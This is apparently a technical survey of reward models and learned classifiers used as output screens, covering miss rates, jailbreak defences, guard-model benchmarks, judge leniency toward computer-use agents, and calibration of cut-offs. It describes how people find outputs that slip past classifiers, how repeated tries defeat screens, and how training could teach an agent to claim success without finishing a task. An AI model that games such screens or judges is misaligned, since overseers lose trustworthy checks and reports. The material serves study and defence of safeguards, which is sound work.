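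Experiments that found no decline are hard to interpret for two further reasons. First, small declines are difficult to detect even with 500 problems. With the normal input, Tulu-3 8B lost 0.5 points on MATH-500 after its peak at n = 64, but the interval ran from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 2.2. Second, rare flaws are almost undetectable at the values of n tested, because a defect in the top 0.01% of scores matters little until n reaches the thousands. Cobbe and colleagues would have reported steady improvement if they had stopped at 400 solutions.

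A developer who sees little change in quality between n = 100 and n = 200 can't tell from the curve alone whether quality has reached a ceiling, is about to fall, or is still rising slowly. Yano and colleagues show that with a perfect scorer, the error rate falls exponentially in n. With normally distributed scores from an imperfect reward model, it falls only roughly as a power of n, even when accuracy approaches 100% as n grows.

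## How well do learned screens catch bad outputs?

Learned screens can catch almost all of the bad outputs that turn up in ordinary use. They do much worse on bad outputs that are unlike their training examples, and on ones that somebody has deliberately searched for. The miss rate also depends on how many good outputs a developer is willing to reject.

### The injury classifier of 2022

The clearest early measurements come from a story-writing system by Ziegler and colleagues, which used a classifier to reject continuations in which a character was injured. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote the continuations, and the classifier, about a ninth of that size, estimated the chance that each one contained an injury. The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples. They counted anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut as an injury, and treated "unsure"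 labels as injuries to make the classifier cautious.

The researchers set the cut-off by how much screening reduced quality. People compared screened and unscreened continuations of the same stories, so a 50% preference rate for the screened text would mean that screening did no damage. The researchers chose the strictest cut-off at which the 95% confidence interval for this rate stayed above 48%, which meant rejecting any sentence with an estimated chance of describing an injury above roughly 0.2%. In a fresh comparison on 5,000 prompts, readers preferred the screened text 49.4% of the time, give or take 0.7 points. A prompt counted as a loss for the screened text if none of 100 attempts passed the screen.

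The screen rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. During redrawing it rejected 50–60% of all proposed sentences, because the prompts with the most rejections also needed the most redraws, so each accepted sentence took two or more draws on average. Quality hardly suffered, presumably because a sentence can be just as well written without an injury in it. Ziegler and colleagues warn that such a strict cut-off may not suit other open-ended tasks.

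Of the 100,033 ordinary continuations in a test set, 2,447 contained injuries, and the baseline classifier missed two of them. The researchers estimated that the whole system would fail 3.0 times per 100,000 outputs (95% interval 0 to 7.0), compared with about 2,400 times without the screen. Their estimate gives extra weight to prompts for which few continuations pass, because a simple count of accepted continuations under-represents those prompts.

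The researchers then trained the classifier on its own mistakes. People wrote passages describing injuries that it missed, a language model paraphrased them, and people using an editing tool found more. The final classifier also missed two injuries in the test set, and its estimated failure rate was 2.2 per 100,000, with an interval from 0 to 5.6. Ziegler and colleagues did not consider the difference noticeable. They said the intervals are probably too narrow, because one more missed injury on a heavily weighted prompt would raise the estimate considerably.

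### Why a low failure rate did not settle the worst case

At 2.2 failures per 100,000, someone reading the system's ordinary outputs would read about 45,000 before finding an injury. But contractors trying to write an injury that the final classifier would pass needed only 26 minutes on average with the editing tool, and 44 minutes without it. The failure rate was measured on a sample of prompts and sentences that included almost none of the cases the contractors found.

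The extra training clearly helped on only one of the two measurements. Contractors had needed 13 minutes with the tool and 20 without it to find a mistake in the baseline classifier, and training on mistakes doubled the time needed to find a new one. The failure rate on ordinary prompts showed no clear benefit.

Search time is an unreliable measure because it depends on who is searching. The contractors mostly found borderline cases, such as a sentence implying that a character's father had died in the past. One researcher spent about an hour searching and found a sentence that passed the screen even though it describes a character's heart exploding.

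### Classifiers in commercial use

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. After every token, its output classifier estimates the probability that the full response will be harmful, and generation stops if the estimate passes a cut-off. The system doesn't generate another response, so a false rejection leaves the user without an answer. The cut-off must therefore be much more lenient than the story system's.

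According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of its classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 points and used 23.7% more compute. The second version adds only about 1% more compute. Most of this saving comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the language model's internal activations while the model writes. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Because a flag from the probe leads to a second check instead of a refusal, Anthropic can set a strict cut-off for the probe without annoying many users.

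*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs. A serious failure here is an attack strategy that got detailed answers to more than five of the test's target questions.

| Design | Relative compute | Production queries refused | Serious failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
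| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The savings in compute are large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the oldest design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but its later implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

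The closest figure to a false acceptance rate comes from a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break the system. With the cut-off set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe on its own let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. The rate of serious failures per attempt is a different measure, because one strategy has to work on several questions to count as a serious failure.

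### Open guard models

Developers without their own classifier can download an open guard model. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared several of these models with general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. They set each model's cut-off so that it flagged at most 5% of safe responses, then counted the harmful responses it caught. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives similar figures for Llama Guard 3, an older guard model from Meta, on two kinds of violation.

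| Screen | What it checked | Safe items rejected | Bad items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Harmful responses | 5% | 6.8% |
| Shieldstral 1.0 3B | Harmful responses | 5% | 34.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, prompted as a judge | Harmful responses | 5% | 51.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Curated content violations | 9% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Instructions planted to mislead an AI agent | 10% | 46% |

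The two Llama Guard rows show how much the miss rate depends on the kind of bad output. The model learned to recognise harmful content, but an instruction that hijacks an agent may not contain any. A miss rate measured on one kind of failure may therefore not hold for another.

GLM-5.3-Flash missed over half the harmful responses despite having the second-best F1 score, which combines the share of harmful responses caught with the share of flags that are correct. F1 used each model's default verdict, and GLM's verdicts were fairly good. But Ovalle and colleagues found that reasoning models' scores bunch near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust the cut-off. Suppose a judge gives the same near-certain score to 80% of harmful responses and 8% of safe ones. A developer who can flag only 5% of safe responses can't flag every response with that score, and choosing among them at random would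 catch only 50% of the harmful ones.

Iris Content Guard probably leads in part because its developers wrote the safety policy, trained the model on it and built the benchmark around it. They also tested Iris on ten public benchmarks, after removing items whose labels conflicted with their policy. On those, the best reasoning models scored slightly higher than Iris but used far more compute.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent test of 33 systems from 17 developers on the same data, gives a more favourable picture of the field. The best guard models and the best general-purpose models both caught 93–96% of harmful content, with low false rejection rates and no significant difference between the two groups. The guard models were about five times faster. However, the test left out borderline content, which is the hardest to screen. It also used only 300 harmless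 examples of each type, too few to check whether a screen could match the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic reports.

It is unclear whether outputs are harder to screen than requests. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) found that outputs were harder for models of the same size on all three benchmarks that label both. But Iris Content Guard caught 93.2% of harmful outputs, compared with 78.6% of harmful requests.

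Iris Content Guard is meant for reviewing logs, where a false rejection rate of 5% may be acceptable. If 1% of responses are harmful, about five in six of its flags will be mistaken, but only 0.07% of the responses it passes will be harmful. With the same cut-off, a live chatbot would refuse 100 times as large a share of harmless queries as Anthropic's system does.

### Ordinary reward models with a cut-off

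Reward models trained to rank answers can be poor screens when the problems are hard. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B's answers to problems that the model solved less than 30% of the time. It set cut-offs that accepted 1% or 5% of the wrong answers. The table shows how many right answers passed.

| Problems | Reward model | Right answers accepted at 1% false acceptance | Right answers accepted at 5% false acceptance |
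|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen, scoring each step | 15% | 54% |
| MATH500 | InternLM2 7B | 2% | 7% |
| GPQA | ArmoRM | 3% | 5% |
| GPQA | Qwen, scoring each step | 2% | 3% |

Only the Qwen model on MATH500 was clearly useful. With the looser cut-off and an average of two attempts per problem, the system accepted a right answer to 12.6% of problems and a wrong one to 7.2%. So 64% of accepted answers were right, compared with about 13% of all answers. On GPQA, the same model accepted a right answer to 0.8% of problems and a wrong one to 7.9%, so only 9% of accepted answers were right, which is worse than taking answers at random.

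On the hardest GPQA problems, Bae also found that the area under the ROC curve for nine reward models ranged from 0.44 to 0.52, where 0.5 means that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance overall. These cut-offs were strict, and a screen that rejected only the lowest-scoring answers could do better if most of those answers were wrong. But with an area near 0.5, a roughly equal failure elsewhere in the range would offset that advantage. Some of the weakness may also come from applying one cut-off to every problem when scores run higher on some problems than on others.

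### Affordable judges accept too much

Some screens only give a verdict, so a developer can't adjust the cut-off at all. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 models as judges of AI agents that operate computers. Each judge read a record of the agent's actions with the last few screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed its task. People had labelled 1,019 such runs, 284 of which formed a hard set, made up mostly of runs on which the human annotators had disagreed. These are the results for six of the judges:

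| Judge | Successful runs rejected | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected, hard set | Failed runs accepted, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.9% | 11.1% | 30.2% | 30.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.1% | 12.8% | 52.3% | 35.4% |
| OS-Shepherd 35B | 15.0% | 13.8% | 31.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 20.2% | 14.0% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.2% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.2% | 53.7% | 1.2% | 98.5% |

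Across all the judges, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones three to one. The most common mistake was accepting an incomplete task. Sun and colleagues changed 22.7% of verdicts by removing the written record of the agent's thoughts and actions, but only 5–7% by changing the screenshots. The judges relied mainly on the agent's own account, so a failed run that ended with a confident claim of success often passed.

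A lenient judge can still work as a light screen. On the full set, Qwen3-VL-30B rejected 46% of failed runs and almost no successful ones, so its rejections were very reliable. Screening raised the share of successful runs from 43% to 58%. On the hard set, however, it rejected 1.5% of failures and 1.2% of successes, so screening had almost no effect.

Cost is the main obstacle to using a better judge. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100 to judge all 1,019 runs at May 2026 prices, and reinforcement learning can require millions of verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 is cheaper without being lenient, but it rejected about a fifth of the successful runs. Sun and colleagues trained a judge, OS-Shepherd, partly to correct the leniency of cheaper models. It costs 30–60 times less to run than the strongest judges and accepts far fewer failures than most cheap ones, although it still accepted two in five failures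 on the hard set.

### When a screen stops being light pressure

Redrawing from a fixed language model until an output passes the screen makes every passing output more likely by the same factor, so it doesn't favor the screen's mistakes over good outputs that pass. But when a prompt has no good answer, each redraw adds another chance of accepting a bad one. If a screen accepts 5% of wrong answers, a problem that the language model can never solve has a 56% chance of ending with an accepted wrong answer within 16 attempts. Bae simulated a system that used another model's past results to decide which mathematics problems deserved more attempts. With a perfect checker, the system raised the share of problems that one small model solved by 11.1 percentage points. The gain was 12.1 points when the checker rejected 20% of right answers, but it fell to 6.7 when the checker accepted 2% of wrong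 ones and to 0.6 when it accepted 5%.

#### Many tries by a user

A user who wants a bad output can keep asking until one passes. If the screen misses a fraction m of bad outputs and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − m)^k

| Tries | Miss rate 1% | Miss rate 0.1% | Miss rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
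| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 9.5% |

If the screen misses 1% of bad outputs, a user has an even chance of getting one through after 69 tries. The same formula gave the chance that best-of-n returns an output from a defective region at the top of the score range, but the screen's errors can lie anywhere above the cut-off.

Repeated tries at getting a bad output past a screen are seldom independent. Suppose the screen misses 2% of bad outputs on half of all topics and none on the other half. The average miss rate is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 tries on a random topic succeeds is 43% instead of 63%, and more tries can never raise it above 50%. A user who learns from each rejection can have a much higher success rate than the formula gives, as the contractors did with the injury classifier. Randomness in the judge's answers can also help the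 user. When Sun and colleagues reran a judge on the same records with some randomness, 6–9% of its verdicts changed, so resubmitting a rejected output may be enough to get it through.

Retries also leave a record of rejections. If the screen misses 1% of bad outputs, a user trying to get one through needs 100 tries on average and triggers 99 rejections first. If the screen wrongly rejects 0.05% of harmless requests, an ordinary user who sends 100 requests has only about a 5% chance of triggering any. A developer who counts rejections per user could therefore stop most persistent attempts early, unless people spread them over many accounts.

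#### Training the language model to pass

Training against a screen can be harmless or very damaging, depending on what else the training rewards. With the usual KL divergence penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, all passing outputs get the same factor, so bad outputs that the screen misses gain no more than good ones. As β shrinks, the trained model behaves increasingly like the original model with the screen attached.

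The result changes if a second reward favours the bad outputs. Suppose 3 in 100,000 passing outputs are bad, as in the story system, and they earn one point more than the others because readers find them exciting. Training raises their share to 0.4% with β = 0.2 and to 40% with β = 0.1. Redrawing from the original model would have left it at 3 in 100,000. If training rewards the classifier's score instead of a pass, it also pushes towards the outputs the classifier scores as safest, so errors at that end of the range start to matter.

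Training could easily exploit the lenient judges of computer-use agents, because an agent can learn to claim success more readily than it can learn to complete a difficult task. There is little direct evidence on how quickly a model in training finds a screen's mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to write sentences on which two versions of their classifier disagreed. The model often wrote harmless sentences that one version wrongly rejected, rather than descriptions of injuries that the other had missed, and its outputs became repetitive. They dropped the idea without measuring it carefully, and they used 2022 language models, so their failure is weak evidence that a screen would withstand training today.

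## Why does a cut-off need more than a correct ranking?

Best-of-n compares outputs to the same prompt, so it works as long as the reward model ranks those outputs correctly. A screen with a single cut-off also needs a given score to mean roughly the same quality for every prompt. Training on comparisons doesn't ensure this, so screening can fail even when the outputs to each prompt are ranked correctly. Best-of-n can still pick an unacceptable output, because a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best one is good enough.

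### The undetermined offset

For one comparison, the Bradley–Terry training loss is

loss = log(1 + e^−(r_c − r_r))

The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs' scores, so adding the same offset to every score for one prompt doesn't change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that this offset can differ between prompts. If every comparison uses two outputs to the same prompt, training on 50,000 prompts leaves 50,000 offsets undetermined. A network may give similar prompts similar offsets, but the loss doesn't enforce this.

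Picking the best output requires only a correct ranking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with a perfectly accurate ranking is optimal for best-of-n at every n. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that developers don't need the Bradley–Terry model, because the aim is to identify the best response and any training method that recovers the right order would do that.

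Scoring errors matter much more when applying a cut-off than when picking the best output. Suppose a reward model perfectly ranks the outputs for each of two prompts, but its scores for prompt B are all 2 points higher than those for prompt A.

| Output | Score for prompt A | Score for prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Good | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Bad | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Bad | 0.2 | 2.2 |

Best-of-4 returns a good output for both prompts, but a screen with a cut-off of 1.8 rejects both good outputs for prompt A and passes both bad outputs for prompt B. No other cut-off works for both prompts. Any value between 0.5 and 1.1 separates good from bad outputs for A but passes everything for B, and any value between 2.5 and 3.1 separates them for B but rejects everything for A. The training loss doesn't penalize this fault, because the gaps between scores are the same for both prompts.

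Comparisons between outputs to different prompts would fix the prompts' offsets relative to one another. If annotators found the good outputs to A and B equally good, training would pull their scores towards each other. One offset common to all prompts would remain, but a developer could allow for it when choosing the cut-off. Sun, Shen and Ton see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt, though they were interested in better rankings rather than cut-offs. Annotators may also struggle to say whether a poem is better than a tax calculation.

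Training a reward model on single outputs labelled right or wrong also prevents its scores from being shifted freely, because each score has to predict a label. The predictions may still be more accurate for some prompts than for others.

### How much real scores vary between prompts

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* found that median scores varied widely across 100 prompts, with 960 responses to each, and rejects a fixed score threshold as inadequate for that reason. The shape of the score distribution also varies between prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) plotted scores against ranks for 100 responses to each of ten prompts, using a reward model trained on preferences about helpfulness. For most prompts, the points were well off the straight line that perfect calibration would give, and how far off they were varied by prompt. Subtracting a separate constant for each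 prompt would therefore not make these scores fully comparable.

Differences between prompts aren't always errors, because a language model may answer some prompts better than others. Iyengar used correctness labels to examine this in the SWE-bench Verified experiment. A problem's average estimated probability of a correct patch had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of attempts that solved it. Even ideal estimates would be higher on average for easy problems, so the correlation isn't a fault in itself.

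The area under the ROC curve was 0.79 with patches from all problems pooled together, but 0.75 within single problems. The pooled figure is higher partly because the scores help to distinguish easy problems from hard ones. This doesn't help with picking the best patch, since all the candidates are attempts at the same problem. It can help a single cut-off, but mainly by making the system reject more patches to hard problems. In the invented example, where the offset has nothing to do with quality, the pooled area is lower, at 0.75 for the two prompts together compared with 1 within each prompt.

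Iyengar also found that this verifier was more lenient on easy problems. When the cut-off was chosen by assuming the same error rates for every problem, accuracy was 2.36 percentage points lower than with the best choice in hindsight. Allowing the error rates to vary by problem reduced the gap to 0.33 points. Judges that only accept or reject answers showed a similar pattern on GPQA, where their acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers correlated with question difficulty.

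The right cut-off can depend on how the text will be used. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85, which might be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical research. Even a perfect measure of toxicity would need different cut-offs for these two uses.

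### When every candidate is poor

Best-of-n always returns one of its candidates, so even a perfect ranking can't protect the user when all of them are bad. If 5% of a language model's outputs to a prompt are good, all 16 candidates in best-of-16 will be bad 44% of the time.

Rho and Lee address this by changing the question put to annotators, who may reject every output they see. They give rejection a fixed score of zero. With two outputs scoring r₁ and r₂, the model of the annotator's choice becomes

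P(annotator rejects both) = 1 / (1 + e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If both outputs score 0, the probability that an annotator rejects both is 33%. If we add 2 to both scores, it falls to 6%. Adding a constant to the scores now changes the predictions, so the annotators' choices determine that constant. A positive score means that an annotator would accept the output more often than reject it, so zero is a natural cut-off. The standard for acceptance can also differ between prompts. Rho and Lee expect annotators to demand more of factual answers than of creative writing.

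Developers who collect such data have to leave the proportion of rejections as it is. Suppose annotators reject everything in 10% of cases, and a developer resamples the data to raise this to 50%. This lowers every score by 2.2 points, according to a formula that Rho and Lee take from research on choice models. The ranking doesn't change, but a cut-off at zero now rejects many acceptable outputs.

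At least one public dataset already has suitable labels. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could indicate that neither response was valid, but according to Rho and Lee, the dataset's makers used this label only to remove examples during data cleaning.

#### What the experiment found

Rho and Lee tested the idea on a small scale, using a language model with 270 million parameters to continue the openings of film reviews. An output counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it more likely positive than not. The same classifier, with random noise added, replaced human annotators. The standard was the same for every prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can learn standards that vary between prompts.

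They counted the cases in which the highest-scoring output scored above zero but was unacceptable. Over what the text describes as 1,000 test prompts, these wrong acceptances rose from 104 at n = 1 to 210 at n = 32, even though the average true quality of the selected outputs also rose. Drawing more candidates made the best one more likely to be good, but on hard prompts it also made it more likely that a bad output would score above zero by mistake.

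To offset those extra chances, Rho and Lee raised the cut-off with the number of draws. They collected scores on hard prompts, where very few outputs scored above zero, and let F(t) be the share of those scores at or below t. The cut-off τ for n draws then satisfies

F(τ)^n = F(0)

The cut-off rises with the number of draws so that the chance of at least one draw passing stays the same as for a single draw with a cut-off of zero. For example, if 95% of outputs to hard prompts score below zero, the cut-off for 32 draws is the 99.84th percentile of those outputs' scores. In the experiment, the cut-off rose from 0.26 at four draws to 0.75 at 32.

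The system drew 16 outputs, stopped if the best one passed, and otherwise drew 16 more. Wrong acceptances fell to 63, and the mean true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The detailed counts in the table add up to 2,000 for each method rather than 1,000, so the percentages are safer to rely on than the totals.

| Method | Outputs accepted | Unacceptable outputs among them | Acceptable outputs rejected |
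|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, no cut-off | 2,000 | 387 (19%) | 0 |
| Best-of-32, cut-off at zero | 1,749 | 210 (12%) | 74 |
| Up to 32 draws, calibrated cut-off | 1,116 | 63 (6%) | 548 |

In the first row, the zero cut-off wrongly accepts 210 outputs, but it rejects another 177 bad ones that plain best-of-32 would return. Even a cut-off at zero therefore removes nearly half of the bad outputs, while rejecting only 74 good ones.

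The calibrated cut-off did much more harm than the small drop in mean reward suggests. It left 44% of cases without an accepted output, and 62% of its rejections were mistakes. The mean reward probably includes rejected outputs. If it covered only accepted outputs, it should have risen, since a larger share of those were acceptable. For a customer-service chatbot that passes unanswered queries to a person, the main drawback would be the extra queries for staff to handle.

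### Cut-offs based on score quantiles

A developer can also avoid the offset by setting a separate cut-off for each prompt, based on the scores of other outputs to that prompt. Rejecting the lower half would work perfectly for both prompts in the invented example, and it would still work after any change of scale that kept the order, including the prompt-specific distortions that *InfAlign* found.

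Estimating a quantile takes extra draws. With 20 outputs per prompt, the estimate of the 10th percentile has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a screen meant to reject the worst 10% might easily reject 3% or 17%. Drawing those 20 outputs would also remove the main advantage of a light screen, which otherwise needs only 1.11 draws per answer.

Systems that already sample many outputs can get the estimate with less extra compute. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N* uses the 99th percentile of scores as its benchmark for each prompt, estimates it by fitting a curve to the scores above the median, and stops sampling when the best output so far is close enough to it. Jacobson and colleagues use a regression fitted on other prompts to predict the quantile of the best score in their first batch.

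Quantiles don't show whether any output is good enough. A screen that rejects the lowest-scoring tenth of outputs does so even when all of them are excellent, and it passes the rest even when all of them are dangerous. Jacobson and colleagues accept this limitation for preference scores, which are only meaningful when comparing outputs for the same prompt. They note that raw scores are better for maximising average accuracy when the reward measures correctness and is comparable across prompts.

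### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off that limits errors on new prompts. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies it to questions that a language model answers through several chains of reasoning, returning no answer when confidence is too low. A developer runs the system on N prompts with known answers and counts how many wrong answers each possible cut-off would accept. To limit wrong answers to a share α of prompts, the standard rule is to choose the most lenient cut-off that satisfies

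(wrong answers accepted + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next prompt as an error. With 999 labelled prompts and a target of 1%, the cut-off can accept at most nine wrong answers. With fewer than 99 labelled prompts, even a cut-off that accepted no wrong answers would fail the test.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), which filters the claims in generated text, notes that the guarantee holds even with a poor scorer, but that a poor scorer can make the filter stricter. Another language model rated its confidence in each claim from 0 to 1, and the ratings fell on only a few distinct values. A cut-off can't meet an arbitrary target when so many scores are tied, so the method adds a small random amount to each score.

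The guarantee requires the labelled prompts and future prompts to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. If users start asking about a new subject where scores run 2 points higher, bad outputs may pass far more often than the target allows.

The guarantee also holds only on average across prompts, so a 5% error rate could mean 10% on half of the prompts and none on the rest. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the guarantee doesn't provide certainty about any single answer.

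Conformal calibration therefore doesn't remove the offset. Suppose half of the labelled prompts resemble prompt A and half resemble prompt B, and the system draws one output for each. To meet a 1% target, the cut-off has to be above 2.5, the higher of the two bad scores for B. The system then makes no errors, but it never answers a prompt like A.

#### The cost in unanswered prompts

A system that never answers meets any error target, as *Pause and Reflect* acknowledges. The rule above limits wrong answers as a share of all prompts, including unanswered ones. If the target is 1% and the system answers a tenth of prompts, up to 10% of its answers could be wrong.

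*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) considers a stricter target, which limits errors among the answers that the system does give. If a share μ of outputs would be wrong without a screen, any method that meets a lower target α has to leave at least this share of prompts unanswered:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If 30% of answers are wrong and the target is 5%, even a perfect reward model has to withhold at least 26% of all answers. A less accurate one also withholds right answers, which raises the share. The formula treats μ as fixed, so a developer who can sample new answers may do better by replacing wrong answers instead of withholding them.

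Chen and colleagues designed a method for systems that draw another output when one fails the cut-off. They measure the risk of each cut-off by the worst human rating among the candidates that pass. A stricter cut-off can therefore never raise the measured risk, and the guarantee covers whichever passing output the system returns. The method can target the average harm in the worst tenth of cases, which suits rare but serious failures better than an overall average.

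They tested the method on toxic text, using 10,000 prompts and up to 40 Llama 2 7B responses to each. An existing toxicity classifier stood in for human raters, and versions of it retrained on a skewed sample scored the responses for the screen. The least accurate version's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57 with the original classifier's, yet the method kept toxicity within the target on prompts it hadn't used for calibration. With more accurate scores, it needed fewer draws per answer.

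Offsets can greatly increase the number of draws needed to get an output that passes. Chen and colleagues calculate this number by dividing one by each prompt's pass rate and averaging the results over all prompts. If outputs pass 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 2% of the time on the other half, the average is about 26 draws per answer. A developer who looked only at the overall pass rate of 46% would expect about two.

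#### Cut-offs that adapt to the prompt or change over time

Some recent methods adapt the cut-off to the prompt. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) draws a set of candidates and keeps those that pass the cut-off for that prompt. The cut-off is meant to leave at least one correct answer in the set with a chosen probability. This limits how often the screen discards every correct answer, but wrong answers can also pass, so another method still has to choose among the remaining candidates.

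*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) updates the cut-off during use, as a verifier checks more outputs. The verifier has to check withheld outputs as well as released ones. Otherwise the developer has no evidence about whether a more lenient cut-off would be safe, and the system keeps its current one. When checks are expensive, the verifier can check a random sample instead. The guarantee still holds, but checking one output in ten can make certifying a more lenient cut-off take up to about ten times as long.

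## What does ranking accuracy fail to show about the best and worst scores?

A reward model can rank 98% of pairs correctly and still make best-of-64 return one of the worst outputs almost half the time. Another can rank 99% correctly and still fail to reduce the share of the worst outputs when used to discard only a small fraction of outputs. Ranking accuracy averages over pairs from the whole score range, so errors confined to a small part of that range barely change it. On real data, though, most of the reward models that failed among the highest scores also ranked poorly across the whole range, so their low ranking accuracy was a sign of the problem.

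### The same accuracy with opposite strengths

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs of outputs to the same prompt in which the better output gets the higher score. When outputs are either right or wrong, only pairs with one right and one wrong output count. Ranking accuracy then equals the area under the ROC curve, as long as both figures use the same pairs and count ties as half.

Two reward models with the same ranking accuracy can suit different uses. Suppose half of all outputs are good. Model C scores half of the good outputs above everything else and orders the rest at random, so it suits picking the best outputs. Model D scores half of the bad outputs below everything else and orders the rest at random, so it suits screening out bad ones. Both models rank the good output above the bad one in 75% of good-bad pairs.

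| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Bad outputs after rejecting the lowest-scoring tenth | 48.1% | 44.4% |
| Bad outputs from best-of-2 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Bad outputs from best-of-16 | 0.7% | 33.3% |

With model D, everything the light screen rejects is bad, which is the best possible result for such a screen. With model C, a third of the rejected outputs are good. Best-of-2 gives the same result with both models because that result depends only on the area, but model C is far better at best-of-16.

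A developer could tell the two models apart by measuring a partial area, which covers only the part of the ROC curve that matters for one use. For strict screens and heavy picking, this would be the area under the curve where the cut-off accepts at most 10% of bad outputs. For light screens, it would be the area to the right of the curve where the cut-off accepts at least 90% of good outputs. Model C gets 52.5% of the largest possible area at the strict end and 10% at the light end. Model D gets 10% at the strict end and 52.5% at the light end. A score with no information would get 5% at both.

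Partial areas require each output to be classed as either good or bad. When quality is a matter of degree, Gui and colleagues' tail excess provides a similar measure for the highest scores. It is the average quality of outputs scoring above a chosen quantile, minus the average quality of all outputs.

For the lowest scores, the simplest measure is the share of bad outputs that pass a fixed cut-off. The overall share of correct accept-or-reject decisions is a poor substitute when bad outputs are rare. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, gives the example of John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts. They were 96.6% correct, but forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct.

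### Two nearly perfect rankings

Suppose a reward model ranks all the outputs to a prompt correctly, except that it puts the worst 1% above everything else. It misorders a pair only when exactly one of the two outputs comes from that 1%, which has probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, so its ranking accuracy is about 98%. But best-of-64 returns one of the worst outputs whenever the 64 draws include one, which happens 47% of the time.

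Suppose a reward model ranks the worst 1% of outputs at random and the rest correctly. Only about 2% of pairs include one of those worst outputs, and the model misorders about half of those pairs, so its ranking accuracy is about 99%. But a screen that rejects the lowest-scoring tenth catches only a tenth of the worst outputs. They still make up 1% of what passes, the same share as with no screen.

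| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Share of the worst 1% that the light screen catches | Worst outputs among those the screen accepts | Worst outputs from best-of-16 | Worst outputs from best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 100% | 100% | 0% | almost none | almost none |
| Worst 1% at the top | 98% | 0% | 1.1% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| Worst 1% scattered | 99% | 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

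When the worst outputs get the highest scores, picking the top-scoring of n outputs still works well for small n. The average pick beats 82% of unselected outputs at n = 9, where it peaks, but only 52% at n = 64. When the worst outputs are scattered across the scores, the other picks keep getting better as n grows, but the worst ones never become rarer among the picks.

If a reward model's errors are confined to the top fraction d of its scores, they can lower ranking accuracy by at most 2d − d², because only that share of pairs includes an output from that range. With d = 0.1%, accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. Yet picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs would select one from that range 63% of the time.

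A tail measure can also miss the defect if it covers too much of the range. Suppose quality is an output's true rank, from 0 to 1, and the reward model gives its highest scores to the worst 1% of outputs. The tail excess is then −0.495 for the top 1% of scores but +0.37 for the top eighth, because excellent outputs outnumber the terrible ones there. A developer who plans to use best-of-n should therefore look at roughly the top 1/n of scores.

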